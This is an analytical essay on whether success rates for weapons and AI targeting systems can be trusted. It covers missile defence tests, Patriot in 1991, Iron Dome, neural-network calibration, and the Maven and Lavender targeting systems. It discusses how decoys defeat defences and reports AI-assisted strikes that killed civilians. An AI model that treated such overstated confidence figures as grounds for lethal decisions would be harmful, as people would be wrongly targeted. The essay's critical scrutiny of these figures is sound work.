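People also disagree about which failures should count. In five of the long-range system's eight failures, the kill vehicle had no chance to hit the target. The interceptor stayed in its silo twice, once because of a software configuration and once because a support arm didn't retract. The kill vehicle failed to separate from its rocket three times. Leaving out those five tests gives 10 hits in 13 attempts, or 77%.

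Supporters of the system can fairly use the 77% to argue that hitting a warhead in space is feasible. It is the wrong figure for a president deciding whether to rely on the system, because it leaves out failures, such as a silo arm not retracting, that would also let an enemy's warhead through. The failures to separate happened in 2000, 2002 and 2013, so they were not just early problems with a new design. The Missile Defense Agency attributes two of the Aegis failures to operator error, including one in which the interceptor never left the ship.

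The agency reasonably leaves out one kind of test. When the target missile malfunctions and nobody launches an interceptor, it records a "no-test", because the event provides no evidence about how well the defence works.

The 18 attempts between October 1999 and May 2017 averaged about one a year. Five of the first eight, through the end of 2002, were hits. The next two failed. Five of the last eight, from 2006 on, were hits, so the record through May 2017 shows no improvement. The agency has since announced successful intercepts in March 2019 and December 2023. With the hits in 2014 and 2017, that makes four successful tests in a row, which is apparently what the agency meant in its 2025 memo by a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade.

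Four hits in a row are some evidence that the engineers have fixed the system's problems. The system had hit in 8 of its 16 attempts by the end of 2013, and if its chance of hitting were still one in two, it would hit four times in a row only about 6% of the time. But four hits fall far short of showing that the next interceptor is certain to hit.

The more serious objection, which Grego shares with Gronlund and Wright, is that the test targets lacked the decoys an enemy would use. A light balloon can serve as a decoy because space has no air to slow it, so it travels alongside the heavy warhead. If the defence can't tell the warhead from one decoy and picks between them at random, an interceptor with a 56% chance of hitting what it aims at has a 28% chance of hitting the warhead. With nine decoys, the chance is 5.6%.

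The defence could instead fire at every object. Firing four interceptors at each of ten objects would use 40 of the 44 interceptors then planned, to stop one warhead.

The Missile Defense Agency replies that flight tests "provide data to anchor models and simulations" and are not meant to reproduce every attack. Analysts then use the models and simulations to verify how the system would perform. The agency says it also tests sensors, runs ground exercises and holds wargames, and that the results so far give it confidence that the system is effective, including against long-range missiles.

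This answer is sound for some of what the tests leave out. Nobody can afford to fly an interceptor at every combination of speed, angle and time of day, and a model that predicted the outcomes of eighteen flights might reasonably fill in the gaps between them. The answer doesn't work for decoys because, as Gronlund and Wright point out, the agency can't know in advance what an enemy's decoys will be like. Testers can't learn whether they guessed correctly by flying against a target they built themselves. The lack of a realistic test leaves the success rate against decoys unknown and gives good reason to expect that it is lower than 56%, but it doesn't show that the system would fail.

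### When a tested rate is an upper limit

A commander can sometimes treat a tested success rate as an upper limit on how well a weapon will do in war. This works when combat differs from the tests only by adding things that can only make success less likely, such as jamming, decoys or an opponent who turns. The Sparrow's 57% was an upper limit for the missiles of the 1960s because combat added worn electronics and enemy fighters and removed none of the difficulties present in the tests.

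A tested success rate can be too low if the weapon improves after the tests. Based on its earlier record, the long-range missile defence of 2014 would have been expected to hit two targets in its next four tests, but it hit all four. The rate can also be too low if the enemy is less capable than the testers assumed. A test against pilots who evade would have given too low a rate for the Iraqi pilots of 1991. Commanders have good reason to treat a tested rate as an upper limit against an enemy who has seen the weapon, but they need a separate argument for any other enemy.

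After a weapon's success rate drops, it tends to recover quickly if three conditions hold: someone can tell why the shots failed, the faulty part can be changed without redesigning the weapon, and the enemy doesn't adapt again before the fix is made. Ukraine's guided bombs met all three for a time. It is unclear whether Patriot meets the third. The Sparrow didn't meet the second, because no update could have made its vacuum tubes sturdy, and its results improved only with a later generation of missiles.

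The age of a rate matters less than what the enemy has been able to do since somebody measured it. Let h be the chance that the enemy brings an effective countermeasure into use in any one week, and t the number of weeks since the last good measurement. Then

expected rate = old rate × (1 − h)ᵗ + rate after the countermeasure × [1 − (1 − h)ᵗ]

For a weapon like Excalibur, with an old rate of 70% and a rate of 6% under jamming, an h of 10% gives an expected rate of 48% after four weeks, 24% after twelve and 10% after half a year. If h is 1%, the expected rate is still about 55% after half a year. The same measurement can therefore be much less useful in one war than in another.

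Nobody can look up h, but some conditions clearly raise it. An enemy learns from each shot it sees, so h rises once a weapon is in daily use. Patt told Congress that a new weapon is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. The value of h is also higher when the countermeasure is easy, like flying low, or already exists, like a jammer that needs only a new frequency. An enemy has less to study when a weapon has stayed in storage, but it can still read about the weapon's tests and prepare decoys years ahead.

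Decision software that learns from combat records can hide a drop in a weapon's success rate. Suppose it recommends a shell based on its success rate over all shots so far, and crews fire the same number each week. If the real rate was 70% for six weeks and then dropped at once to 6%, the software would show 38% six weeks after the drop. A year after the shell's first use, it would still show 13%, more than twice the real rate. Using only the last twenty shots would remove the old successes sooner, but chance alone would then move the figure up or down by about ten percentage points.

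Oktenli's rule that a success rate is valid only under tested conditions would have protected a gunner whose equipment could detect jamming. The screen could have removed the 70% as soon as the jamming began. The rule would have helped a Patriot crew less, because the first missile to swerve looks like any other until it swerves. To guard against such changes, test results also need an expiry date, and the screen needs to show the date of the most recent shots used to calculate the rate.

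People who prefer to act on the number can answer that writing down the 70% makes such a drop easier to notice. If a shell hits 70% of the time, five shots in a row should all miss only about once in 400 tries. An artillery battery could therefore discover within a morning that something had changed, as long as someone could see where the shells landed.

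## Can anyone establish what happened in an engagement?

Anyone who compares a predicted success rate with a real one depends on battle damage assessment, the effort to establish what an attack did to its target. Artillery crews can sometimes send up a drone to see where a shell landed, but it is much harder to see what happened when two missiles met ten kilometres up at night.

The Patriot missile's record in the 1991 Gulf War shows how hard it can be to establish what happened in an engagement. Patriot was the first defence against ballistic missiles to be used in combat. About 80 Iraqi Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot batteries fired 158 interceptors. They "engaged" about 44 of the Scuds, which means only that they launched at least one interceptor at each.

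### From 98% to 9%

In February 1991 President Bush told workers at Raytheon, which makes the Patriot missile, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!" (The Christian Science Monitor, *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*, 1992). The official figures then fell. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a review by six physicists, gives the overall rates. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) quotes the Army's separate figures for the two countries. The last row of the table comes from *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

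| Date | Who gave the figure | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1991 | President Bush | 98% (41 of 42) |
| March 1991 | US Army | 96% |
| May 1991 | US Army | 69% |
| December 1991 | US Army | Over 80% in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | About 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel, 59% overall |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strong evidence of a kill in about 9%, weaker evidence in another 16% |

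Of the 44 engagements, about 28 were over Saudi Arabia and 16 over Israel. Success rates of 80% and 50% respectively would mean about 30 successes, or 69%, so the December claim was much the same as the one in May. The April figures mean about 26 successes, and GAO's 9% means about four.

The earliest claims were so high partly because Patriot's displays misled the crews. Iraq had lengthened its Scuds to double their range, and they usually broke up as they fell, so the warheads arrived with a stream of debris. *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis and Postol, 1993) cites a report that about 47 of the interceptors flew at debris and 24 at empty sky.

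Patriot recorded a "probable kill" if an interceptor detonated near the target's predicted position. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuze could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill and the system would still record one. At that distance, the warhead's pellets spread over 36 times the area, so very few would hit the target. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, told Congress that on Patriot's first day of operation in Israel, batteries reported hits on warheads that flew on and exploded on the ground. His testimony appears in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992).

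### How the Army scored an engagement

After the war, the Army put each engagement into one of three categories. A **warhead kill** meant that Patriot had made the warhead explode or burn, or turned it into a dud. A **mission kill** meant that Patriot had diverted the Scud, which did no significant damage in the defended area. **No kill** meant that the warhead had exploded fully on the ground and caused significant damage.

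An engagement in which every interceptor missed and the Scud blew up in empty desert didn't fit any of these categories. There was also no category for engagements whose outcome nobody could establish. Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown". In its second study, the Army did grade its evidence as high, medium or low confidence, and scored two outcomes as unknown.

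Hildreth had read the Army's classified evidence for the earlier claims. He found tracking data for only about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, and those data showed that a Patriot had fuzed on its target in only one case. Patriot units didn't routinely use data recorders, apparently because the Army feared the recorders would cause malfunctions. An operator who wanted a record of an engagement had to press a button to print one while under attack.

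The Army therefore relied heavily on after-action reports, which people often write from memory. Hildreth cautioned that radar recordings from the cruiser Vincennes had contradicted what its officers remembered about shooting down an airliner in 1988.

One of the Army's two main sources was a spreadsheet that staff had compiled from telephone calls. *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992), GAO's testimony to Congress, states that in several instances operators reported destroying more warheads than there were missiles. The officer in charge of the spreadsheet said he had kept it to follow events, not as an analysis. Hildreth found credible evidence for every stage of the engagement in only one claimed kill.

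### When silence counts as a kill

The other main source was a draft report on ground damage. If it mentioned no damage, the Army took that as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. But the report covered only about a third of the Saudi engagements. It was the work of one engineer, who spent 24 days in Saudi Arabia and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. By then, people had often filled in the crater and removed the debris. Some units hadn't looked for damage. According to Hildreth, the warhead could have fallen in open or thinly populated areas in about a fifth of the claimed kills.

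A lack of reported damage is weak evidence that a Scud was destroyed if intact Scuds often cause none. Lewis and Postol note that fewer than one in four of all the Scuds reportedly caused casualties or significant damage, mainly because the missiles were so inaccurate. Suppose that an intact Scud causes reported damage 25% of the time and a destroyed one never does. An analyst who initially thought a kill and a miss equally likely should raise the probability of a kill only from 50% to 57% after hearing of no damage. If the analyst instead counts every such case as a kill, a defence that never hits anything will appear to have a 75% success rate.

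Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organisation MITRE, defended the use of ground damage as evidence before the House committee. He said that a Scud's 500 to 600 pounds of explosive would demolish almost any house, and that nobody could mistake such damage in a populated area. His argument is good when the missile is over a city. If people there would report 95% of explosions, a lack of reports should raise the chance of a kill from 50% to 95%.

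Some Scuds were duds from the start. On 19 January, before Patriot was operating in Israel, a Scud warhead hit a building in central Tel Aviv and was later found intact. If a Patriot had engaged that missile, the Army could have counted the dud as a warhead kill. Investigators found that several Scuds counted as kills had concrete warheads, little explosive or broken wires. To credit Patriot with the duds, the Army needed to show that they were more common among the Scuds Patriot engaged than among those it didn't.

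The Army also relied on the assumption that Patriot could be expected to destroy Scuds because it had done well in tests. Such an assumption is a serious problem for anyone checking a prediction. Suppose a system predicts a 90% success rate, and after 100 engagements analysts can establish the outcomes of only 40, of which 20 were successes. If they assume that the other 60 went as predicted, they will add 54 successes and report 74%. That rate looks fairly close to the prediction, mostly because analysts used the prediction to fill in the missing results.

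Not all the errors favoured Patriot. Hildreth found one engagement that the Army scored as no kill, even though its method would have allowed it to claim a success.

### What television cameras could show

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and his colleague George Lewis used news footage that the Army had left out of its scoring. Camera crews had filmed many of the engagements, often from hotel roofs.

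News cameras record 30 frames a second, and a Scud at the usual interception height moved about 67 metres between frames. A Patriot had to burst within about 5 to 10 metres to destroy it, so the videos can't confirm a kill, but they can show a large enough miss. A Patriot's fireball hangs almost still in the air for 10 to 15 frames, so it serves as a fixed point for measurement. Lewis and Postol measured the gap between the fireball and the Scud in the first frame that showed both, then divided it by the distance the Scud moved per frame.

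In one engagement, Lewis and Postol measured a gap of 6 millimetres on their screen, and nine frames later it was 12 millimetres, so the Scud had moved about 0.7 millimetres per frame. The first gap was therefore about nine frames of movement, or about 600 metres at 67 metres per frame. The Patriot could have burst at any time since the previous frame, which could reduce the miss by one frame of movement, but it would still be more than 500 metres. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least three frames of movement.

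For the 17 Scuds with the best footage, they counted 32 interception attempts, of which 24 were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball covered the Scud, so they looked at what happened next. Sometimes an object came out of the fireball on the same path and a flash appeared where it hit the ground. Adding 12 Scuds with less complete footage brought the total to 29 engagements. They judged 28 to be failures, left one unsettled and found no warhead kills.

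Critics had objected to the method before the full study appeared. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) collected the views of experts who thought the videos unusable, though GAO did no technical review itself. The experts said that flat pictures can't give a true distance, that test ranges film at 120 to 250 frames a second, and that broadcasters may have spliced footage from different engagements. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that a Scud moves so far between frames that even a perfect interception would look late on video.

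Sullivan and colleagues accept some of these points but show that most don't damage the method. Zimmerman's delay can account for one frame's movement, not nine. A ruler marked every 67 metres is too coarse to show whether a Patriot burst 10 metres from a Scud, but it can show that one burst 500 metres away. Lewis and Postol also used unedited tapes where they could. Sullivan and colleagues do reject Lewis and Postol's claim that air friction could explain why the warheads glowed, and think something must have been burning.

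The flashes on the ground are harder to interpret. Zimmerman said that a dud could also produce a flash by hitting the ground at high speed, and cited tests of a missile with no explosive. Lewis and Postol could compare the flashes in their videos with those of several Scuds known to have killed people or wrecked buildings, but a similar appearance in distant night-time video doesn't prove that a warhead exploded.

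A rebuttal, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argues that Lewis and Postol's criteria "virtually guarantee" a verdict of failure. This is partly fair. Of the 28 engagements they scored as failures, 19 had a flash on the ground or extensive damage, but the other nine had neither. In four of those nine, for example, every visible interceptor missed, but the camera lost the Scud before it landed, so an interceptor that nobody filmed might have hit it. "Unknown" would have been a more accurate score for all nine. Lewis and Postol filled gaps in the evidence with the result they expected, much as the Army had.

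### Weak evidence of success is not evidence of failure

For about four kills, GAO found strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, or a radar track that showed the Scud slowing sharply amid debris. For about seven more, the Army had high confidence but weaker evidence, such as computer data showing that a Patriot had come close. GAO concluded that the data from Patriot's computers could not prove whether Patriot had destroyed the warheads.

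The 9% is therefore the share of engagements with good evidence of a kill, not Patriot's success rate. The House committee nearly treated it as the success rate when it wrote that "a strong case can be made" that Patriot hit only 9% of the warheads, though it conceded that the true figure could be higher.

If the four best-supported kills are real, Patriot succeeded in at least four of the 44 engagements, or 9%. If the 19 failures with a flash or damage are also real, it succeeded in at most 25, or 57%. This upper limit could be slightly higher, because the videos may show one or two engagements twice. The Army's count of 26 successes is possible only if Patriot succeeded in nearly every engagement that was not filmed or whose outcome is unclear.

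The true rate was probably much closer to the bottom of that range, at least in Israel. Israeli teams checked impact sites quickly and had test-range cameras near Tel Aviv. Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps damaging two others, out of about 16 engagements. Their assessment is much better evidence of failure than the gaps in the Army's files.

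Suppose someone had predicted a 60% success rate before the war. The prediction was almost exactly right by the Army's final count, but if the true rate was 10%, it was six times the true rate. No statistical test can show how accurate the prediction was, because the two sides disagree about the outcomes it would be tested against.

### What counts as a success

Some of the disagreement about Patriot was over definitions. The Army's 26 successes included about 23 warhead kills and three mission kills, so counting only destroyed warheads lowers the rate from 59% to 52%. Officials told Davis that an Israeli assessment had treated any explosion on the ground as a failure. A warhead that was diverted into a field and exploded there would then be a success under the Army's definition but a failure under the Israeli one.

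Even a hit might not count as a success. Lewis and Postol saw two Scuds change in appearance as they left a Patriot's fireball, which suggests that the Patriot had hit them. They then saw a flash when each Scud reached the ground. Both engagements would count as successes if the prediction was the chance of hitting the missile, but as failures if it was the chance of protecting the people below.

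The success rate also depends on what the successes are divided by. The Army's 26 successes took 158 interceptors, or about six each. Patriot's deputy project manager thought the number of interceptors was irrelevant to the system's effectiveness, but Davis disagreed. The number would also matter to a battery running short of interceptors.

None of these rates includes the harm done by what fell on people afterwards. The Army left out damage from the Scuds' fuel tanks, although it had described a falling tank as an effective weapon. According to Lewis and Postol, a Patriot that dived into the ground probably caused one incident in Riyadh that killed or injured people.

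### Bombs that may have hit

GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review of the air campaign in the same war, checked claims by manufacturers and the Pentagon against the data commanders had used at the time. It found that many of the claims were "overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data, or unverifiable", even though pilots who drop guided bombs often film the impact, which should make their results easier to check.

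Its best-known finding concerned the F-117 stealth aircraft. The Pentagon had claimed that 80% of the aircraft's laser-guided bombs hit their targets. GAO could not corroborate a third of those hits, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Independent reported that crews released their bombs only 75% of the time, and that a scheduled mission had a 41% to 60% chance of a hit.

Simple arithmetic gives figures close to both ends of that range. If all the claimed hits were real, the chance of a hit on a scheduled mission was 60% (0.80 × 0.75). If the uncorroborated third were all misses, the hit rate falls to 53% and the chance per mission to 40%. GAO's range reflects the evidence better than a single figure, because it doesn't count a bomb with no clear record as either a hit or a miss. The 80% also left out missions on which crews released no bomb.

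A hit often did not destroy the target. The Spokesman-Review reported that aircraft needed between four and ten laser-guided bombs to attack a target such as a bridge, not one as had been claimed. A bridge with a hole in its deck may still carry trucks, so someone has to watch whether the enemy keeps using it.

An official named Frostic objected that the most complex weapons had faced the toughest defences, which made comparisons with older weapons impossible. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud*, an editorial on GAO's earlier summary of the study, said it was "difficult to imagine worse military advice". These critics had a reasonable case against ranking expensive aircraft with cheap ones. But strong defences can only help explain why bombs missed, so the objection doesn't make the uncorroborated hits any more certain.

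### Working backwards from damage

If nobody can score individual engagements, an analyst can ask whether the defence reduced total damage. Postol tried this for Patriot before he used the videos. Damage in Israel was greater after Patriot arrived than before. The increase could have been due to chance, but he argued that it was inconsistent with a 96% success rate.

Armstrong (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel*, applies a more careful version of this approach to Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets. The main difficulty is that Israel was also building shelters and improving its sirens. Armstrong separates the effect of interceptors from the effect of these other measures by comparing casualties with property damage. Interception protects both people and property, while a shelter protects mainly the people inside it. If interceptors work,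 insurance claims for damaged property should fall, and if shelters work, casualties should fall further than claims.

Armstrong compares the 2014 operation in Gaza with two conflicts before Iron Dome existed, the 2006 war in Lebanon and the 2008–09 operation in Gaza. In 2008–09, each rocket that reached Israel led to an average of 2.39 property claims. In 2014, with Iron Dome in place, the average was 1.16. The 2014 rockets also had larger warheads, and after adjusting for blast area, Armstrong calculates that claims per rocket were 59% lower than in 2008–09. Compared with the 2006 war, they were 75% lower. He infers that Iron Dome stopped between 59% and 75% of all dangerous rockets in 2014.

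The result for 2012 is much less clear. Claims per rocket were 32% lower than in Lebanon but 10% higher than in the earlier Gaza operation, so Iron Dome may have stopped anywhere from hardly any of the dangerous rockets to a third of them. The estimate depends on which earlier conflict is used as the baseline, because the conflicts differed in many other ways. Armstrong acknowledges that his method can show only a correlation.

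The Israeli military claimed that Iron Dome intercepted about 85% of the rockets it tried to stop in 2012 and 90% in 2014. These figures don't directly contradict Armstrong's, because his cover every rocket that could do harm, including those heading for places without a battery. But the official counts are also open to dispute. For 2012, the military reported 421 interceptions and 58 hits on urban areas, a success rate of 88%. Israeli police counted 109 hits, which would lower the rate to 79%.

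Postol also studied photographs and videos of Iron Dome, and in 2014 he estimated its success rate at below 5%. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's result for the same year. Better shelters could explain a fall in deaths and injuries, but they wouldn't prevent damage to buildings.

In a later conflict, two very different success rates could both be correct. The National Interest's *Israel Just Put Doubts About the Iron Dome to Rest* reports that Iron Dome intercepted 380 of the 975 rockets that reached Israel, or 39%. The military said those 380 were 97% of the rockets heading for populated areas. The rates differ because Iron Dome is designed to let rockets fall on empty land. A mayor would want the second rate, but a farmer might prefer the first because it also counts rockets that could land in fields.

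### Strikes that hit the wrong people

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader in the Syrian village of Barisha. Project Maven's target-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm.

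The software correctly detected a vehicle, and the weapons hit it. A record of detections and hits would show two successes. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, so its record might not show any civilian casualties.

The case comes from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties. The Intercept co-published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. It mainly covers Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by American special forces. The military keeps secret which strikes used the software, so Shabibi can't compare them with strikes that didn't. He looks instead at civilian harm after Maven arrived, which increased, and he finds no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

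This before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused the increase. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, which could have raised the number of deaths with or without Maven. The total also depends on the number of strikes. Suppose 20 strikes killed 10 civilians before the software arrived, and 60 strikes killed 24 afterwards. Deaths more than doubled, but deaths per strike fell from 0.5 to 0.4. If only 15 of the 60 strikes used the software, the other 45 could account for the whole increase.

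Shabibi's finding is still a fair challenge to people who say AI has already made strikes safer, since they would need evidence of their own. The best available test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon can run this test, because only the Pentagon knows which strikes used Maven.

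## Is the confidence of learned models accurate?

The confidence of image classifiers is easier to check than that of battle damage assessments, because researchers already know what each test picture shows. They can count how many of the labels a model gives with 90% confidence are correct. Such counts have often shown that the confidence is too high. A simple correction usually fixes this, but only while new pictures resemble the ones used to fit the correction.

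### How training raises the score

A neural network is a long series of calculations with adjustable settings, often millions of them. During training, a computer changes the settings little by little until the network labels its training examples correctly. The formula that rescales its raw scores into confidence scores is called softmax:

confidence in a label = e^(raw score of that label) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

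If a vehicle's raw scores are 4 for "launcher", 2 for "fuel truck" and 1 for "bus", the confidence scores are 84%, 11% and 4%. If the raw scores double to 8, 4 and 2, "launcher" is still the top label, but its confidence rises to 98%.

Training tends to enlarge a network's raw scores, which raises its confidence. For each example, the computer calculates a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, and adjusts the network's settings to reduce it. The penalty is 0.17 at 84% confidence and 0.02 at 98%, so larger raw scores still reduce the penalty even after the network labels every training image correctly. The network still makes mistakes on new images, many of them now at 98% confidence.

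Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, the network's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its penalty rose because the probabilities it assigned had become less accurate. Larger networks tended to be more overconfident, though Guo and colleagues didn't claim to have proved the cause. A five-layer network of a 1998 design was less accurate on the same photographs but much better calibrated.

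### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this gap is expected calibration error. Testers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of correct labels. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |share correct − average confidence|

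Here is an invented example with 200 labels in three bins.

| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50–65% | 40 | 55% | 24 (60%) | 5 points |
| 65–85% | 60 | 75% | 39 (65%) | 10 points |
| 85–100% | 100 | 95% | 80 (80%) | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 15, or 11.5 percentage points. For a crew that acts only on labels above 85%, the 15-point gap in the top bin matters more. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which they call the maximum calibration error.

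Even the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin can understate the gap for one type of label. Suppose the top bin contains 80 "truck" labels, of which 72 are correct, and 20 "launcher" labels, of which 8 are correct. Overall, 80% of the bin's labels are correct, but only 40% of its launcher labels are.

Small samples can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model labels 20 images at 80% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 80% by about seven points on average, by chance alone. A calibration error of a few points therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many predictions were in each confidence bin.

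### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, worked best in most of their tests. It divides every raw score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. If T is 2, raw scores of 8, 4 and 2 become 4, 2 and 1, and the confidence in "launcher" falls from 98% to 84%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Developers find T by trying values on images they kept out of training and choosing the one with the lowest penalty, which takes a fraction of a second.

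On CIFAR-100, this single-number correction reduced the 110-layer network's expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers, raised the error to 25.5% because 5,000 images were too few to fit them all. For the same reason, the single-number correction should be safer for a developer who has only a few dozen pictures of a rare missile.

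*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that the newest image models of its time were among the best calibrated, so the findings above don't show that today's models are overconfident. An army has to measure the calibration of the specific model it is buying.

### When the images change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose the temperature T and the images the model would later label came from the same source. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran a large comparison of methods without that assumption. They found that both accuracy and calibration got worse as the data became less like the training data, and that corrections such as temperature scaling did not fully fix the calibration.

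Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks did better. If three networks give "launcher" 95%, 55% and 30%, the average is 60%, and their disagreement is a warning. But networks trained on the same pictures have the same gaps in their training data, so all three could misclassify a good decoy.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test in which a target recognition program's confidence far exceeded its accuracy. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the experimental program had done well under ideal conditions, with a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. With another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%.

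If failure did nine times as much harm as success did good, an operator who applied the threshold rule to that 90% would lose, on average, 6.5 times the gain from a success on each action (0.25 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5). Simpson's figure is rough, and the article doesn't say how many images were tested, but a 65-point gap is too large for a modest sample to explain.

Simpson said the cause was the wrong training data. Choosing a value of T with oblique images would not have fixed the problem, because those images gave no information about how the program would perform on overhead ones. Developers would have needed labelled images from the new angle. According to the article, these are often scarce in military work, because Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians. Developers increasingly generate artificial training images instead, but these will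 help only to the extent that they resemble the images the sensor will produce.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of software that identifies targets in radar images, lists changes that a system should withstand, including differences in a vehicle's pose, its moving parts, partial cover, the speckle typical of radar, and jamming. Testers need to report calibration separately for each of these, because an average can hide poor calibration on one of them.

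Researchers have not found a general way to keep a model's confidence accurate when conditions change. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) still describes the standard methods as relying on new data to resemble the old. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers a partial remedy that needs no images from the new conditions. The method filters fine detail out of images during training, so that the network relies less on textures that vary from one source to another.

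On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, this reduced a measure of calibration error by 40%, so an error of ten points, for example, would fall to six. Similar gains might be possible when an army changes its cameras. They are less likely against an enemy, who can design decoys to deceive the network, which nobody does with tissue samples. An inflatable launcher, for example, copies the coarse shape that the filter leaves in place.

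### Confidence from language models

A language model can supply a percentage in several ways, and they don't measure the same thing.

**Probabilities of answers** come from the softmax probabilities that a language model computes for every possible next piece of text as it writes. A tester can give the model a multiple-choice question and read off the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on. This works less well for longer answers, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "a launcher is at the farm" and "the farm has a launcher", split the probability between them.

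OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) measured these probabilities on exam questions. The expected calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points after the model's initial training on text to 7.4 points after further training, which included training on human preferences. In preference training, people compare answers, and the model is adjusted to produce more of the answers they prefer.

Rewarding right answers can make a model's probabilities inaccurate. Suppose a model gives A a 70% chance of being right and B a 30% chance, and both figures are accurate. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but if it always answers A, it will be right 70% of the time. Training that rewards right answers therefore pushes the model's probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

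GPT-4 is now an old model, and OpenAI's figures don't separate preference training from the rest of the further training. *From the Inside Out* (2026) offers some evidence of the same upward pressure on confidence in a newer model. It tracked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, during training on competition mathematics and found that its confidence rose, then levelled off at about step 100. However, this was not preference training, and rising confidence harms calibration only if accuracy doesn't rise with it.

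**Confidence stated in words** is the answer a chatbot gives when an operator asks how sure it is. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls such figures "notoriously poorly calibrated". But in ForecastBench, the forecasting contest described earlier, the best language model's probabilities scored fairly close to those of superforecasters. Both findings can be right, because a model may give sensible odds for elections but poor ones for whether a document supports a claim.

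Roitman suggests using small specialised models for decisions with a fixed list of answers, partly because these models are easier to calibrate. Deciding whether a vehicle is a launcher or a bus is one example. The small models are also faster, answering in 10 to 70 milliseconds, while large language models typically take between half a second and five seconds.

**Agreement among repeated answers** treats each of the model's answers like a panel member's vote. If a staff officer asks the same question 32 times and gets the same answer 26 times, the agreement is 81%. With 32 answers, chance could move that figure by about 14 points in either direction. The larger problem is that all 32 answers may depend on the same outdated report. A better test would be to remove one document at a time and check whether the answer changes.

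These measurements are a weak guide to military use because they were made on exam questions and mathematics problems, where the answers are known and nobody has altered the evidence to mislead the model.

### What Lavender's 90% measured

The best-known accuracy figure for a targeting system in use comes from the war in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who had first-hand experience with AI targeting. They said a system called Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and rated other people by how closely they resembled those members.

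According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. This figure was an estimate of precision (the share of flags that are correct). The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

A random sample of the system's selections is the right way to estimate precision, and several hundred cases are enough for a fairly narrow range. If the sample was 300 people and 270 passed, the precision for that list was probably between 86% and 93%. The sources said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. If the sample represented all of them, between about 2,600 and 5,200 were not affiliated with Hamas.

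The sample could not represent everyone flagged if the threshold moved, and one senior officer, B., said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold adds people with a lower predicted chance of being militants. For example, if 20,000 people were flagged at 90% precision and a lower threshold added 17,000 at 60%, precision for the whole list would fall to 76%. The army would have needed a new sample each time it moved the threshold.

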